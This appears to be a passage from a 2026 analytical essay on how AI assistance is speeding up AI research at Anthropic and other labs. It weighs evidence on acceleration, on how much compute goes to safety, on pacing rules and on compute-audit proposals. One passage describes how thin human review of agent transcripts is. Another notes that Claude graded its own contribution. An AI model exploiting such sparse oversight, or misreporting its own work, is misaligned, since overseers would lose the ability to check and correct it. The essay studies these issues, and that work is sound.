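METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on capability research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

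The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At those rates, if computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast to double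 overall progress, while Cotra assumes two to three times.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In the simple model above, researchers need nine times as much labour to make discoveries three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI now speeds up researchers' labour about tenfold, close to the twelvefold estimate Anthropic staff give informally. A tenfold speed-up helps more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

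By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on measurements Anthropic published. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude graded how automated they were. Having Claude grade its own contribution weakens the measure, though the rise is probably too large to be a grading error.

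People directly check only a small fraction of what the agents do. According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read. If safety research depends on human judgement, faster agents mostly add to the work waiting for human review.

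### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof, so nobody had to grade the attempts. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and AI has since been applied to research mathematics.

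AI has made less progress on open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan also help lead CRUX, a Princeton project that tests agents on long, realistic jobs. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), an agent in the project built an app that reached the App Store, but research papers written by agents were rejected.

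The same gap appears within capability research. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic also compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research project with what a researcher had done, and the models' suggestions were better 64% of the time. But the company had picked 129 moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so these choices were easier to improve on than usual.

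This makes it less likely that AI will help equally with all research, but it also gives some reason to doubt that capability research is about to race ahead on its own. Capability researchers have to choose directions too, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. But success at hacking is easy to check, so slow progress on open-ended research would delay help with alignment more than it would delay the danger.

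### How companies divide the work

If AI does a growing share of research, it matters what that research is about. The closest thing to a direct measurement is Anthropic's estimate that, in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

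These two figures don't show how much of the AI-driven computing went to safety. The 12% could include all of the safety work or none of it, so the share could be anywhere from none to half. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so 6% understates the effort. The figures also cover only a single week, which may not be typical.

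*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This method probably overstates the share of safety research, because companies have good commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer to hide safety research. It would be useful to know how many agent-hours are spent on each kind of research and how many of the resulting projects succeed.

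### Whether companies will use AI labour for alignment

One critic of plans to have AI align its successors points out that AI companies already employ many human-level researchers but assign only a small minority of them to alignment. The critic asks why, if most human-level AI should work on alignment, most of these people don't. The leading company says it has to keep advancing to stay competitive. It will have the same excuse when it first builds human-level AI, because its nearest rival may be only a few months behind.

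Companies could answer that human-level AI will be much more dangerous than today's, so it will make sense to change priorities then. That would be reasonable, but the critic would find it more convincing if companies showed some willingness to change them now. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which shows how strong the competitive pressure is.

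In reply to the critic, a commenter argued that companies may not need to change the share of research effort they devote to alignment. If a company always devotes 5% and AI makes all its researchers ten times as productive, that 5% does as much work as half the company used to do. But the other 95% also does ten times as much, so a fixed share works only if the difficulty of alignment doesn't grow as fast as the research. The commenter also expected the chance of success to keep rising with the share devoted to alignment, and thought that pausing capabilities at about human level for even a few years would help enormously.

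OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which is some evidence that companies will slow down. But a company can slow down without changing what its AI works on. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation of its most capable models as well as training, so it presumably gave researchers little extra time to study them.

### Timing a slowdown

Carlsmith's case for holding back while AI is most useful to safety depends on someone recognising when that is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a rule for this proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would agree on a series of capability limits, and each would commit not to cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Safety progress would therefore have to come first at each limit, however fast capability research could go.

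The limits would depend partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it is trained to act as an assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. For instance, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit and still train a model that is much better at hacking. The safety milestones are even harder to define, because they concern the judgements that people are worst at.

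A company that waits for a clear signal may wait too long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. If well-informed people can miss a doubling while it is happening, the rule needs to start early, with a wide margin.

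The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favours a conditional version, in which policymakers would give companies incentives to move resources away from the dangerous activities if automated research crosses a risk threshold. Companies could use those resources to spread existing AI more widely, or for research that makes models safer and society more resilient. Only the research would bring help with alignment sooner.

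### Reserving computing power

Companies can promise a share of their computing power to safety, as OpenAI did when it announced 20% for Superalignment, but outsiders need a way to check that they keep the promise. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, who started it, and what code and data it used. People and AI would classify the jobs as capability work or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and an outside auditor would verify them.

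In their example, capability research's share of a company's computing power falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, so a limit on capability research doesn't by itself produce much more safety research. The company would also need to set a minimum for safety research.

A minimum would be harder to verify. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. An error that size is small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%. But if it means 6% of all computing power, it is larger than the 4% that a company without limits spends on all non-capability research in their example.

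Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This might include debate training and weak-to-strong methods, since both can make a model better at its tasks. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much as capability work rather than too little, because companies would otherwise relabel capability work as safety work. They want to exempt narrow safety work so that companies can use their remaining computing power for it. But they suggest dropping that exemption as one possible fix if auditors find the definition too hard to apply. Safety research would then compete with capability research for the same limited allowance.

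### Preparing measures and training judgement

People can start on some of the slow work before AI can do the rest. In the example at the beginning, the half that stays at human speed takes six months. If researchers finish four months of it before the first useful model arrives, the tool takes another 2.6 months instead of 6.6, which is soon enough even if capability progress keeps accelerating. For alignment, much of the slow work is designing tests and checking that they measure the right thing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested having a language model search years of discussion on the forum LessWrong for alignment ideas that agents could test against a score. This would take little effort to try, though it would favour ideas that are easy to measure over ones that may matter more.

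Better elicitation on judgement tasks would leave less of the work to people, but an AI with better research taste would also speed up capability research. For help with safety to come first, developers would have to train the judgements that matter mostly for safety, such as whether a result from small models will hold for a large one. The answers are already known in some cases. For example, Wen and colleagues' agents found a method that closed most of the performance gap on small models but made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. A developer could collect hundreds of such results, ask models to predict which ones would carry over, and measure their accuracy before anyone has to rely on them.
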